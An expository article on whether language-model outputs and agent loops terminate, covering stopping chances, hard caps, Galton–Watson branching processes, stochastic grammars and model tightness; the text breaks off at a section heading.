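# Guaranteeing that language models and agent loops terminate

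## What it means for a text generator or an agent to stop

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A model that generates text this way is called autoregressive. This procedure does not fix the length of the text. The output ends when the software picks a special stop token (often written EOS, for "end of sequence") or when something outside the model cuts it off.

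An AI agent adds a second loop around this one. A program calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output, such as running a command or editing a file, feeds back the results and calls the model again. This agent loop has no built-in length either. The study of termination asks whether such processes end, and how soon. Mathematicians studied these questions for random populations, grammars and programs that make random choices well before language models existed.

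### One run from prompt to end

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a small but complete agent run. A programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The program behind the agent passes this request to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format, requesting the test command. The program runs the command, gets three failures, appends them to the text and calls the model again. The second output requests the contents of two files. The third requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reports the fix in a plain sentence, with no tool call. The program continues only while the outputs contain tool calls, so the run ends.

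Each pass through the loop, one model call plus the tools it triggers, is a turn, and this run took four. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the reply.

Within the fourth turn, the token loop also has to end. After the last full stop, the model again computes a probability for every token. Suppose the stop token gets 0.9, and tokens that would open another sentence share the remaining 0.1. A decoding rule then picks the next token from these probabilities. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes both deterministic and random rules. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, so it ends the output here. Plain random sampling ends it nine times in ten and otherwise continues. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable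 tokens, so it cannot pick a stop token outside that group, whatever probability the model gave it.

The key quantity is therefore the stopping chance, the probability that a process ends at a given step if it has not ended before. It depends on both the model and the decoding rule. Many models have more than one stop token, so the stopping chance is often the sum of several tokens' probabilities. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists two stop tokens for the post-trained Qwen3 models and three for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models.

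Models learn their probability of stopping from training texts that end in a stop token, and they can learn to stop too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) recounts work on translation models that gave too much probability to short outputs and broke off early, and on image-captioning models, trained on long captions, that kept writing after they had covered everything relevant. Researchers can see what stopping depends on in a very small network doing a very regular task. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) examines a minimal recurrent network that repeats a stored sequence a requested number of times. Unlike an open-ended request, this task specifies how much to write, and the network's internal state carries the number of output steps remaining. When the experimenters shifted that state to match one fewer copy, the network stopped one copy earlier and wrote the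 same tokens up to that point.

### Three guarantees

Almost-sure termination means that the process ends with probability one. Endless runs may be possible, but their total probability is zero. There may be no limit on the number of steps a run can take, and the average may be infinite. Finite expected length means that the average number of steps is finite. A hard bound is a number of steps, tokens, seconds or dollars that no run can exceed. A hard bound on steps implies finite expected length, which in turn implies almost-sure termination, but the reverse implications do not hold in general.

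The simplest case is tossing a fair coin until it lands heads, which *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) uses as an example of a program with randomness. The tossing stops with probability one, after two tosses on average, but the number of tosses has no upper bound because any finite number of tails can come first.

For less obvious cases it helps to have a formula. Write h(t) for the stopping chance at step t, where a step is one token of an output or one turn of an agent. To be still running after n steps, a process must have survived each of them, so the probability S(n) of that is a product of survival chances:

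S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

This product determines which of the three guarantees hold. The process ends almost surely if S(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. It has a hard bound of N steps if S(N) is exactly zero. The average length is the sum S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + …, with S(0) = 1. A run that lasts three steps is still going after zero, one and two steps, so it contributes to the first three terms. *Intersection Types and (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination* (2020) computes the expected running time of random programs in the same way.

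If a run has a constant 0.01 chance of stopping at each step, its average length is 1/0.01, or 100 steps. The chance of passing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so more than a third of runs would exceed a budget set at the average. Longer runs quickly become rarer, with about one in 150 passing 500 steps and about one in 23,000 passing 1,000.

The stopping chance can also fall as the text gets longer, for example to 1/(t+1) at step t. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) build a small recurrent network that behaves exactly this way in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. The chances of surviving each step are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. In their product, each numerator cancels the previous denominator, leaving S(n) = 1/(n+1). This goes to zero as n grows, so the process ends with probability one. But its average length is infinite, because it equals the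 harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without bound.

This process looks harmless in a short test. Half its runs end at the first step, and only 1% pass step 100, compared with 37% under the constant chance. But after about 640 steps, more runs are still going under the falling chance than under the constant one, and these rare, very long runs make the average run length infinite.

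If the stopping chance falls faster, even almost-sure termination can fail. With a chance of 1/(t+1)² at step t, the process could end at any step, but the probability S(n) that it is still running after n steps is (n+2)/(2(n+1)). This falls toward one half, so half of the runs never end. A separate theory covers whether language models can assign probability to endless text in this way.

| Stopping chance at step t | Runs past 100 steps | Runs past 500 | Runs past 10,000 | Average length |
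|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.66% | practically none | 100 |
| 0.01, with a cap of 500 | 37% | none | none | 99.3 |
| 1/(t+1) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% | infinite |
| 1/(t+1), with a cap of 500 | 1% | none | none | 6.8 |
| 1/(t+1)² | 50.5% | 50.1% | 50% | infinite |

A cap of 500 steps is a hard bound on run length, whatever the chance of stopping at each step. In the 1/(t+1) process, it cuts off one run in 501 and lowers the average length from infinity to 6.8 steps. With a cap of a million steps, the average would be 14.4. The uncapped average is infinite because of rare, extremely long runs, so it reveals very little about the length of a typical run.

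A real model's stopping chance depends on the text so far and differs from run to run, so Du and colleagues define h(t) as the average stopping chance over all runs still going at step t. Runs with a high stopping chance tend to end early, which can lower this average over time. Suppose nine prompts in ten lead to a stopping chance of 0.1 per step and the tenth to a chance of 0.001. The average at the first step is about 0.09. If it stayed there, fewer than one run in ten thousand would pass step 100, but one in eleven does. By then nearly all the remaining runs come from prompts with the lower stopping chance, so the average has fallen to about 0.001, although no run's own stopping chance changed. A stopping chance measured on short outputs is therefore a poor guide to long ones.

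An agent's run also depends on things that have no fixed probabilities, such as what a website returns, how a user replies, or what an attacker has planted in a document. In the theory of random programs, an imaginary scheduler can make these choices in the least helpful way. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana give a program whose average running time is finite under every scheduler, but with no single upper bound that holds for all of them, because a scheduler can always keep the program in its opening loop a little longer. When such a bound does exist, researchers call the termination "bounded". The term can mislead, because the bound is on the average running time and a single run can still exceed it.

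There is no general test for the weaker guarantees either. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) shows that almost-sure termination of random programs is harder to decide than the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary ordinary program ends, which no algorithm can answer in every case. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's result shows that a finite average under every scheduler is harder still to decide. People can prove either property for particular processes, as the examples above show. For an arbitrary program wrapped around a model, adding a counter that ends the run is far easier than finding a proof.

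### What can run away

The length of a single output is the easiest quantity to limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the reasons a Claude model's output can end. The model can end it through the tokens it generates, either by finishing naturally or by calling a tool. The output is also cut off if it reaches the developer's token limit or fills the context window (the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once), however unlikely the model has become to stop on its own.

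A sample loop in the same documentation limits each output to 1,024 tokens but doesn't limit the number of model calls, so it runs as long as the outputs contain tool requests. If they always did, the loop would end when the growing record of the run filled the context window. Many agents remove that limit too. Claude Code and Codex both summarise the older history when the window is nearly full and then continue. Bolin mentions the possibility of hundreds of tool calls in answer to one user message. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) rightly argue that a loop that may exit when the model stops requesting tools has no deterministic bound, because the exit depends on model output.

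The number of agents can also grow, since some agents may start others, which may start more. Each agent might stay within its own turn limit while the population keeps increasing. The mathematics of branching processes applies here, because it describes random populations in which each member produces successors.

The money and computing time a run uses depend on all of these and can grow faster than they do. Each turn sends the model the whole record so far, so if every turn adds 2,000 tokens, a hundred turns send about 10 million tokens in total and two hundred turns send about 40 million. Bolin acknowledges that the data sent grows quadratically, but says that reusing earlier computation on the unchanged beginning of the text keeps the model's computation roughly linear. Hou and colleagues also include repeated side effects among the harms. An agent that can write to a database or open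 support tickets may do so on every pass.

### Stopping and finishing

The guarantees above do not ensure a correct result, since a process that ends at its first step satisfies all of them and is useless. With a cap of two turns, the run on auth.ts would have ended before the edit, with the tests still failing. With a cap of three, the file would be fixed and the tests would pass, but the run would end in an error because no turn remained for the closing message. Even a run that ends normally may leave the task unfinished, because the loop ends on any message without a tool call, and as Bolin notes, that message may be a question to the user.

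The opposite failure is to keep generating after the answer is finished. Yang and colleagues saw this while training a small Qwen3 model on its own outputs, with a larger teacher model scoring each token. The student usually ended its texts with one stop token, but the teacher assigned a higher probability to a different one. The teacher therefore scored the student's stop token as improbable, and training made the student less likely to produce it. The student's probability for that token, measured where its outputs ended, fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero. It often reached the right answer early, then repeated itself until it hit the limit of 7,168 tokens.

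Having the software also accept the teacher's stop token barely helped, because the student gave that token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. If that token were the only way to stop and its probability stayed the same at every step, the expected output length would be about a hundred billion tokens, which is finite but useless in practice. Treating all the stop tokens as a single action in the training signal removed much of the problem.

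Different people need different termination guarantees. Those who pay for the computing or own the systems an agent acts on want a hard bound that holds even when the model behaves badly. An engineer planning capacity can work with a finite average, provided the tail is thin. Almost-sure termination matters most to those who treat a model as a probability distribution over finished texts, since without it the probabilities of all finite texts add up to less than one. A user who asks an agent to fix failing tests mainly wants them fixed, and a termination guarantee at most protects that user from waiting forever.

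## When branching processes and random grammars end with probability one

The theory of random populations grew out of a question about surnames. Victorians had noticed that the families of famous men tended to die out. Watson and Galton, in *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* (1874), remark that the same was true of burgesses' families in ordinary towns. Galton wanted to know how much of this decline would occur by chance alone.

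Galton had put the problem to readers of the *Educational Times* the year before. It described a large nation in which every man starts with a different surname. In each generation, a fixed percentage of men have no sons who reach adulthood, another fixed percentage have one, and so on up to five. Galton asked what share of the surnames would have disappeared after r generations. According to Watson and Galton, the first reader to reply got it completely wrong, and Galton then asked a friend, the Reverend Henry William Watson, to try.

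Watson assumed that the percentages stay the same in every generation and that generations do not overlap. Watson and Galton admit that neither assumption is exactly true. The calculation also treats each man's number of sons as independent of every other man's. A population that obeys these rules is a Galton–Watson process, the simplest kind of branching process.

### Extinction as a fixed point

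Write p₀ for the probability that a member of the population has no successors, p₁ for the probability of one, and so on. The offspring generating function packs these numbers into a single formula:

f(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

Let q(n) be the probability that the line descending from one man has died out by generation n. This happens if every son's line dies out within n − 1 generations. For a man with k sons, the probability is q(n − 1)^k, because the sons' lines are independent. Averaging over k gives q(n) = f(q(n − 1)), with q(0) = 0.

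Applying f repeatedly, starting from zero, gives the probability of extinction by each generation. Watson did this by hand, and Watson and Galton call the process "mechanical, but generally laborious". In one example, the number of sons has generating function f(s) = ((3 + s)/4)⁵, as if each man had five chances of a son, each with probability one in four. Watson and Galton report that, of every thousand surnames, 237 disappear by the first generation, 346 by the second, 477 by the fifth and 533 by the tenth.

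These numbers rise at every step and cannot exceed 1, so they approach a limit q, the probability that the line eventually dies out. Since f is continuous, q = f(q), which makes q a fixed point of f, a number that f leaves unchanged.

The function f may have more than one fixed point. The probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1, so f(1) = 1 and 1 is always a fixed point. The extinction probability is the smallest fixed point between 0 and 1, as University of Auckland lecture notes prove. If s is any fixed point in that range, then q(0) = 0 is no larger than s. Because f never decreases, q(1) = f(0) is no larger than f(s), which equals s. Repeating this step shows that every later term is also no larger than s, so their limit, the extinction probability, is no larger than s either.

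Watson settled on the fixed point at 1 and concluded that every surname eventually disappears. This is wrong for the example above, where the average number of sons is 1.25 and the smallest fixed point is about 0.553, so nearly 45% of surnames survive forever. The proportion of names lost was already levelling off, with only six in a thousand disappearing in the tenth generation. The French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had published the correct answer in 1845, but no derivation by him is known.

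### Why the threshold is one successor

Whether f has a fixed point below 1 depends on the mean offspring m, the average number of successors per member. This average is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, which is also the slope of f at s = 1.

The fixed points of f between 0 and 1 are where its graph meets the diagonal y = s. None of the coefficients in f is negative, so on this interval the graph bends upward or is straight, and it never drops below its tangent at s = 1, the line y = 1 − m(1 − s).

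If m is less than 1, the tangent lies above the diagonal everywhere to the left of 1, so the graph does too. There is then no smaller fixed point, and extinction is certain. If m equals 1, the tangent is the diagonal, and a graph that bends at all stays strictly above it until they meet at 1, so extinction is again certain. If m is greater than 1, the graph lies below the diagonal just to the left of 1. Its height at s = 0 is p₀, which is not negative, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere before 1. The process then has a positive chance of lasting forever.

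This argument does not apply to one process with m = 1, in which every member has exactly one successor. Then f(s) = s, so the graph is the diagonal and every number is a fixed point. The smallest fixed point, which is the extinction probability, is zero, so the line never dies out. If the number of successors averages one but varies randomly, extinction is certain.

A branching process is subcritical, critical or supercritical when its mean number of offspring is below, at or above one. In a critical example from Watson and Galton, men have no sons, one son or two sons with equal probability, so the expected population stays constant even as surnames die out. Iterating the formula shows that a third of the names die out in the first generation, about 80% within ten and about 97% within a hundred. After ten generations, the surviving fifth of the names average nearly five men each, which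 keeps the expected total constant.

Mathematicians neglected the model for decades, according to Harris, whose book *The Theory of Branching Processes* (1963) became the classic account. They later applied it to genes, neutrons and cosmic rays.

### A grammar with one symbol

Random text can grow in the same way. A stochastic grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols, and each rule has a fixed probability. The rules keep replacing symbols that are placeholders and leave the others as finished output. The process ends when no placeholders remain.

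The smallest interesting grammar has one placeholder, S. Each S becomes SS with probability p, or the letter a with probability 1 − p. One possible run, S → SS → aS → aSS → aaS → aaa, takes five expansions.

Each S is a member of a population that leaves either two successors or none, so the mean offspring is 2p and the generating function is 1 − p + ps². Chi, in *Statistical Properties of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, solves the fixed-point equation, which has the solutions 1 and (1 − p)/p. The smaller one is the probability that the grammar ends:

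q = min(1, (1 − p)/p)

At p = 0.6, the probability of termination is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. One run in three therefore goes on forever, even though each S has a 40% chance of turning into a letter.

The expected number of expansions, E, satisfies a simpler equation. Expanding the first S takes one step and, with probability p, produces two more symbols, each of which takes E expansions on average. So E = 1 + 2pE, which gives E = 1/(1 − 2p). At p = 0.4 the average run takes five expansions. As p approaches 0.5 the average grows without limit, and at p = 0.5 it is infinite, although the grammar still ends with probability one.

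| p | Chance of ending | Average expansions | Runs past 100 expansions | Runs past 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 5 | 0.2% | practically none |
| 0.49 | 1 | 50 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 0.50 | 1 | infinite | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.51 | 0.961 | infinite | 10% | 3.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.667 | infinite | 33% | 33% |

The middle three rows look similar at 100 expansions, but one grammar has a finite average, one ends with probability one but has an infinite average, and one runs forever about 4% of the time.

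Finished outputs don't show whether a grammar always ends. A run that produces n letters uses the splitting rule n − 1 times and the letter rule n times, so its probability is pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ. For every n, this probability at p = 0.6 is two thirds of its value at p = 0.4. Finished outputs from the two grammars therefore have the same distribution and take five expansions on average, even though the grammar with p = 0.4 always ends and the one with p = 0.6 fails to end a third of the time. Chi proves more generally that if all the symbols of a supercritical grammar can lead to one another, its finished outputs have the same distribution as those of some subcritical grammar.

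### Several symbols

A realistic grammar has many placeholders, and a population can have many types of member. The mean number of offspring is then replaced by the mean matrix M. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of symbols of type j that one symbol of type i produces in a single rewriting.

*A strongly polynomial algorithm for criticality of branching processes* (Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer, 2013) gives the example of a society of commoners and nobles. A common child dies young with probability 3/9, becomes a common adult with probability 4/9, and marries into the nobility with probability 2/9. Common adults have two common children on average. Noble children reach adulthood with probability 4/5, and noble adults have 5/4 noble children on average.

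| | Common child | Noble child | Common adult | Noble adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common child | 0 | 0 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Noble child | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/5 |
| Common adult | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noble adult | 0 | 5/4 | 0 | 0 |

The nth power of the matrix M gives the expected numbers after n generations. In the long run, these numbers grow by a factor of roughly ρ per generation, where ρ is the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of M is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv. With a single type, ρ is the mean number of offspring.

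We can work out this society's spectral radius by hand. Each common child leads to an average of 4/9 × 2 = 8/9 common children two generations later, a factor of about 0.94 per generation. For nobles, the product is 4/5 × 5/4 = 1. Commoners can marry into the nobility, but nobles never become commoners, so marriage creates no further loop. The spectral radius is the larger of the two factors, exactly 1, and both classes die out with probability one. Having two children per common adult doesn't prevent this, because too few of those children grow up.

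The criterion for one type extends directly to several. Suppose the start can lead to every type, and each type's line of descendants has some chance of dying out. Then extinction is certain if and only if ρ is at most 1.

Whether a random grammar always ends is hard to guess from its rules. *Consistency of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (Stüber, 2012) gives a grammar with five placeholders, A to E, each of which directly becomes finished letters with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. But half the time, A becomes a string containing eleven new placeholders. The grammar's spectral radius is about 1.35, which is above 1, so it can run forever.

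Stüber also shows how to confirm this without eigenvalues. The method is to guess a number between 0 and 1 for each symbol and put the guesses into the generating functions. If no result exceeds its symbol's guess, the guesses are upper limits on the true probabilities of ending, for the same reason that the extinction probability is the smallest fixed point. Stüber guesses 0.8 for A and D and 1 for the rest. The results are 0.756 for A, 0.77 for D and 1 for the others, so a run that starts from A ends at most 80% of the time. The true figure, found by solving the equations, is about 60%.

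### When the spectral radius is exactly one

The link between grammars and branching processes goes back to Booth and Thompson's *Applying Probability Measures to Abstract Languages* (1973). Their theorem states that a grammar ends with probability one if ρ is below 1 and does not if ρ is above 1. Papers in this field call a grammar "consistent" if it ends with probability one. Stüber lists three faults in this widely cited theorem: it does not cover the case where ρ equals 1, it fails for some grammars with unused symbols, and it gives no procedure for deciding which case applies.

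Unused symbols can raise a grammar's spectral radius without affecting whether it ends. For example, suppose a grammar starts from S and always turns S into a. Adding a symbol T that becomes TT with probability 0.9, but that no rule for S produces, raises the spectral radius to 1.8, and the grammar still ends after one step.

When the spectral radius ρ is exactly one, a single rule can keep runs from ending. If the only rule for S is "S becomes S", the mean matrix is the single number 1, like that of a critical grammar, but no run ever ends. In the corresponding population, everyone has exactly one successor. A larger grammar can also contain such a rule. If S becomes the letter a half the time and a symbol A the other half, and A only ever becomes A, then ρ is 1 and half of all runs never end.

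Around 1950, the Russian mathematicians Kolmogorov and Sevastyanov stated the general condition for a branching process to end with probability one, including the exception for groups of types that can never die out. Etessami and Yannakakis could find no complete proof in English, and they found errors or missing assumptions in several later texts, including a survey from 2001. They set out to settle the question in *Recursive Markov Chains, Stochastic Grammars, and Monotone Systems of Nonlinear Equations* (2009).

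Their repair is to clean up the grammar before looking at the radius. The test has three steps:

1. Remove every symbol that the start symbol can never lead to.
2. If any remaining symbol can never produce a finished string, answer no.
3. Otherwise compute ρ for what is left, and answer yes exactly when ρ is at most 1.

A grammar is reduced if every symbol can be reached from the start symbol and can produce a finished string. A reduced grammar still terminates with probability one when the spectral radius of its mean matrix is exactly one. A grammar whose only rule for S is "S becomes S" is not reduced, because S can never produce a finished string.

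The proof for a radius of at most one also explains why extinction is certain, perhaps better than the tangent picture does. In a group of symbols that can all lead to one another, if ρ is at most 1, the expected number of unfinished symbols stays below a fixed limit, so the probability that the actual number grows without end is zero. The number can't stay low forever either, because any given population has a fixed chance of dying out within the next few steps, and an event that has the same chance of happening infinitely many times eventually happens. The population therefore dies out with probability one. Etessami and Yannakakis apply this argument to one group at a time, starting with the groups that lead to no others.

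### Deciding by computer

Etessami and Yannakakis check whether ρ exceeds 1 by linear programming, which takes time polynomial in the size of the grammar. Stüber gives a more direct method, whose number of arithmetic steps grows with the cube of the number of symbols.

Esparza and colleagues also need only a cubic number of arithmetic operations, and they solve only systems of linear equations. Their method splits the symbols into groups whose members can all lead to one another. For each group's part of the matrix, it looks for a nonzero vector v with v = Mv. If there is one, ρ is exactly 1 when the entries of v are all positive or all negative, and greater than 1 otherwise. If there is none, the method solves x = 1 + Mx, the equation for the expected number of expansions. If every entry of x is at least 1, ρ is below 1 and x gives the true expected numbers. Otherwise ρ is above 1.

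For the grammar with one symbol, the second equation is x = 1 + 2px. At p = 0.4 the solution is 5, which is the correct average. At p = 0.6 the solution is −5, but the average can't be negative, so the true average is infinite.

Esparza and colleagues tried their method on Harris's model of a ball of plutonium. A free neutron that hits an atom releases 1.22 neutrons on average, so the process would be supercritical if every neutron hit an atom. But some neutrons escape, and a larger share escape from a smaller ball. At the critical radius, the losses balance the gains. Esparza and colleagues divided the ball into 150 layers, treated each layer as a type, and placed the critical radius between 2.981 and 2.982 in the model's units. Harris had estimated 2.9. The hardest check took four seconds, compared with 72 and 588 seconds for two linear programming tools.

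Computing the probability of ending is a different problem from deciding whether it is 1. Watson's method of repeated substitution always approaches the right answer, but it can be very slow. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* (Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis, 2012) illustrates this with the equation x = x²/2 + 1/2, which belongs to the one-symbol grammar at p = 0.5. Getting within a thousandth of the answer takes about 2,000 substitutions, and within a millionth about two million. Newton's method, which follows the slope of the curve toward the solution, halves the error at each step here, so it gets within a millionth in twenty steps.

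Newton's method can also be slow on larger systems. Etessami and colleagues showed that if the program first identifies and removes every symbol whose probability of ending is exactly 0 or 1, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the grammar and the number of digits required. With careful rounding, this gave the first polynomial-time method for approximating these probabilities.

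Checking whether a grammar ends with probability 1 appears to be much easier than comparing that probability exactly with a number other than 0 or 1. For example, deciding whether a grammar ends with probability 1/2 or more is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which is to decide whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for that problem.

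Ordinary computer arithmetic can give the wrong answer near the threshold. In *Computing Least Fixed Points of Probabilistic Systems of Polynomials*, Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer built a family of systems whose spectral radius is very slightly above 1. With seven variables, the excess is less than a billionth. PReMo, a tool that works with rounded numbers, gave probabilities of at least 1 for this system, wrongly implying that it terminates with certainty. Such an error is harmless to someone who runs a program a few times, but it matters when the process restarts many times a second, as in plutonium, where even a tiny chance of a chain reaction per neutron soon produces one.

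### How rare long runs are

Even a process with a finite average length can produce a fair number of very long runs. For example, if the chance of running past n steps is 1/(n + 1)², the average length is about 1.6 steps, but about one run in a million still passes 1,000 steps.

Grammars cannot behave like this, and neither can a large class of programs. Brázdil, Kiefer and colleagues, in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with Unbounded Recursion*, study programs whose procedures can call themselves and one another to any depth. Such a program has a finite set of internal states, a stack of unfinished calls and fixed probabilities for each step. For the runs that end, there are only three possibilities: their length has a hard bound; it has no hard bound but a finite average, and the chance of passing n steps shrinks exponentially; or it has an infinite average, and the chance shrinks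 only like a power of n.

Brázdil and colleagues also bound the chance of a long run for a process that always ends. Let E be the largest expected run time from any symbol. For n at least twice the expected run time from the start, the chance of a run of n steps or more is at most exp(1 − n/(8E²)). To prove this, they add the number of steps taken so far to the expected number remaining. Each step adds one to the steps taken and, on average, removes one from the expected remainder, so the total stays the same on average. The total also changes by only a limited amount at each step so, by a standard inequality, it is exponentially unlikely to move far from its starting value.

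The limit is very loose. For the one-symbol grammar at p = 0.4, where E is 5, it allows up to 1.8% of runs to reach 1,000 expansions, while the true figure is about one in a trillion. The limit is still useful because it holds for every program in the class and requires only the averages.

When the average number of expansions is infinite, the chance of a long run can fall very slowly as the length increases. In the one-symbol grammar at p = 0.5, the chance of passing n expansions is on the order of 1/√n, so n must grow a hundredfold to make long runs ten times rarer. The decay can be even slower when one critical symbol can turn into another. Suppose X₂ becomes two copies of itself or a single X₁ with equal probability, and X₁ becomes two copies of itself or disappears with equal probability. Brázdil and colleagues show that the chance of passing n steps is then at least some constant divided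 by the fourth root of n. Each further layer of symbols takes another square root of n, although the process still ends with probability one.

A small change in a program can move it from one class to another. Brázdil and colleagues describe a program that evaluates random trees of AND and OR conditions. Each node has two branches with probability 1/2 and none otherwise, so the trees are critical and their average size is infinite. But the program skips the second branch whenever the first one settles the answer. On average, each call then leads to about 0.79 further calls instead of one, and the program finishes in about 7.2 steps.

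The theorem also helps choose a timeout for a program that may never end. For any small error rate, Brázdil and colleagues can compute a step limit by which a run that will end has almost certainly ended. A run that passes this limit will probably never end, provided endless runs are not rarer than the error rate. The calculation requires fixed, known probabilities, so it does not apply directly to agents.

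### Grammars learned from finished texts

People usually estimate the probabilities in a grammar from a collection of parsed sentences, each with a tree showing which rules produced it. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the probabilities that make the observed trees most probable. For a grammar, these can be found by counting. If the data contain 100 uses of S and 30 of them follow a certain rule, that rule gets probability 0.3.

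A grammar estimated this way always ends with probability one. In the one-symbol grammar, this is because a finished tree with n letters contains n − 1 uses of the splitting rule and n uses of the letter rule. Splitting is less common in every tree, so the estimate of p is always below 1/2. The average number of expansions in the fitted grammar also equals the average in the data.

Wetherell conjectured the general result in 1980, and Chaudhuri and colleagues proved it for parsed sentences in 1983. *Estimation of Consistent Probabilistic Context-free Grammars* (Nederhof and Satta, 2006) gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the most likely grammar ended only 90% of the time. Dividing the probability of every finished tree by 0.9 makes the total 1. A grammar with the same rules can produce these new probabilities, and they make every observed tree more probable, so the original grammar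 was not the most likely one.

Nederhof and Satta extend the result to grammars learned from sentences without parse trees. The usual method is expectation maximisation, which improves an initial guess in rounds. The grammar ends with probability one after every round, even if the procedure never reaches the best solution. Earlier proofs had excluded some kinds of rules, such as those that replace one placeholder with another.

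Learned grammars are not critical either. Chi shows that grammars estimated by counting are subcritical and that every moment of their tree size (the average size, the average squared size and so on) is finite. Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis prove in *Stochastic Context-Free Grammars, Regular Languages, and Newton's Method* (2013) that grammars learned by expectation maximisation are never critical.

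The theorem can be used to check the data. Researchers took seven grammars from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed English, and found that two had termination probabilities well below one because of errors in the treebank's annotations.

The guarantee covers only the fitted grammar, not the process that produced the data. Suppose someone fits a grammar to the finished outputs of the one-symbol grammar at p = 0.6. A third of the original grammar's runs never end, so they are missing from the data. With enough data, the estimate will therefore settle near p = 0.4, which gives a grammar that always ends.

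The proof also requires that the lost probability can be corrected within the same family of grammars, and that the learning method makes this correction. Neither is assured for a neural language model, so training on finite texts does not by itself guarantee that the model will stop.

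## When a language model can write forever

A language model gives probabilities only for the next token, and these add up to 1. The probability of a finished text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the final stop token. But the probabilities of all finished texts can add up to less than 1, in which case the remainder is the probability that the output never ends.

A model is tight if the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1, so infinite outputs have a total probability of zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) states tightness as the condition that the position of the first stop token is finite with probability 1. Tightness is therefore equivalent to almost-sure termination for software that samples directly from the model's own probabilities.

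Du and colleagues give a small example of a model that is not tight. It is a bigram model, which chooses each letter based only on the one before, and its only letters are a and b. Every text starts with a. After an a, the model writes another a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a b, it always writes another b, so every finished text consists entirely of a's. The text "a" has probability 0.1, "aa" has probability 0.7 × 0.1, and so on, for a total of 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or 1/3. The other two thirds of runs reach a b and repeat it forever.

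Such a leak invalidates calculations that assume every run finishes. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that bounds the probabilities of a language model's responses. Its proof assumes that responses either have a maximum length or end with probability one. Under either assumption, an unfinished text has the same probability as all its finished continuations together. This equality fails in the two-letter model, where one run in five begins with "ab" but no finished text does. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, add that comparing models by perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text, is fair only if we know how much probability each model gives to finite texts.

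Some theorists exclude leaking models by definition. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) defines an autoregressive model so that, for each possible beginning, the probabilities of all finished continuations sum to one. This is slightly stronger than tightness, because it also covers beginnings that the model would never write.

Probability can leak to infinite texts only when a model is defined by its next-token probabilities. If we start with probabilities for all finite texts that sum to 1 and derive the next-token probabilities from them, multiplying those back together recovers the original probabilities, so the total is still 1. Training instead adjusts the next-token probabilities directly.

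### Why infinite outputs need measure theory

All finite texts can be put in a list: the empty text, then all texts of one token, then all texts of two, and so on. The probability of any collection of them is therefore the sum of their probabilities. This doesn't work for infinite outputs, which can't all be listed. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an endless series of fair coin tosses. Each infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × …, which is zero. But one of these sequences must occur, so together they have probability 1, and adding up the zeros seems to prove that 0 = 1.

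Measure theory avoids the paradox by allowing such sums only over lists. It also starts with events that each contain all outputs beginning with a given text, rather than single outputs. The probability of each of these events is a product of the model's next-token probabilities. Carathéodory's extension theorem then gives exactly one consistent probability to every event that can be built from them through lists of simpler events.

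"The output never ends" is one of these events. It occurs when, for every k, the first k tokens contain no stop token. For a single k, the probability of this is the survival probability S(k), so the probability of an endless output is the limit of S(k) as k grows.

Some sets of infinite outputs have no defined probability. Du and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. Under two common axioms of set theory, no rule can give a probability to every set of infinite coin-toss sequences while giving zero to each single sequence. Such sets are very hard to construct and don't matter for questions about termination.

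### A positive stopping chance is not enough

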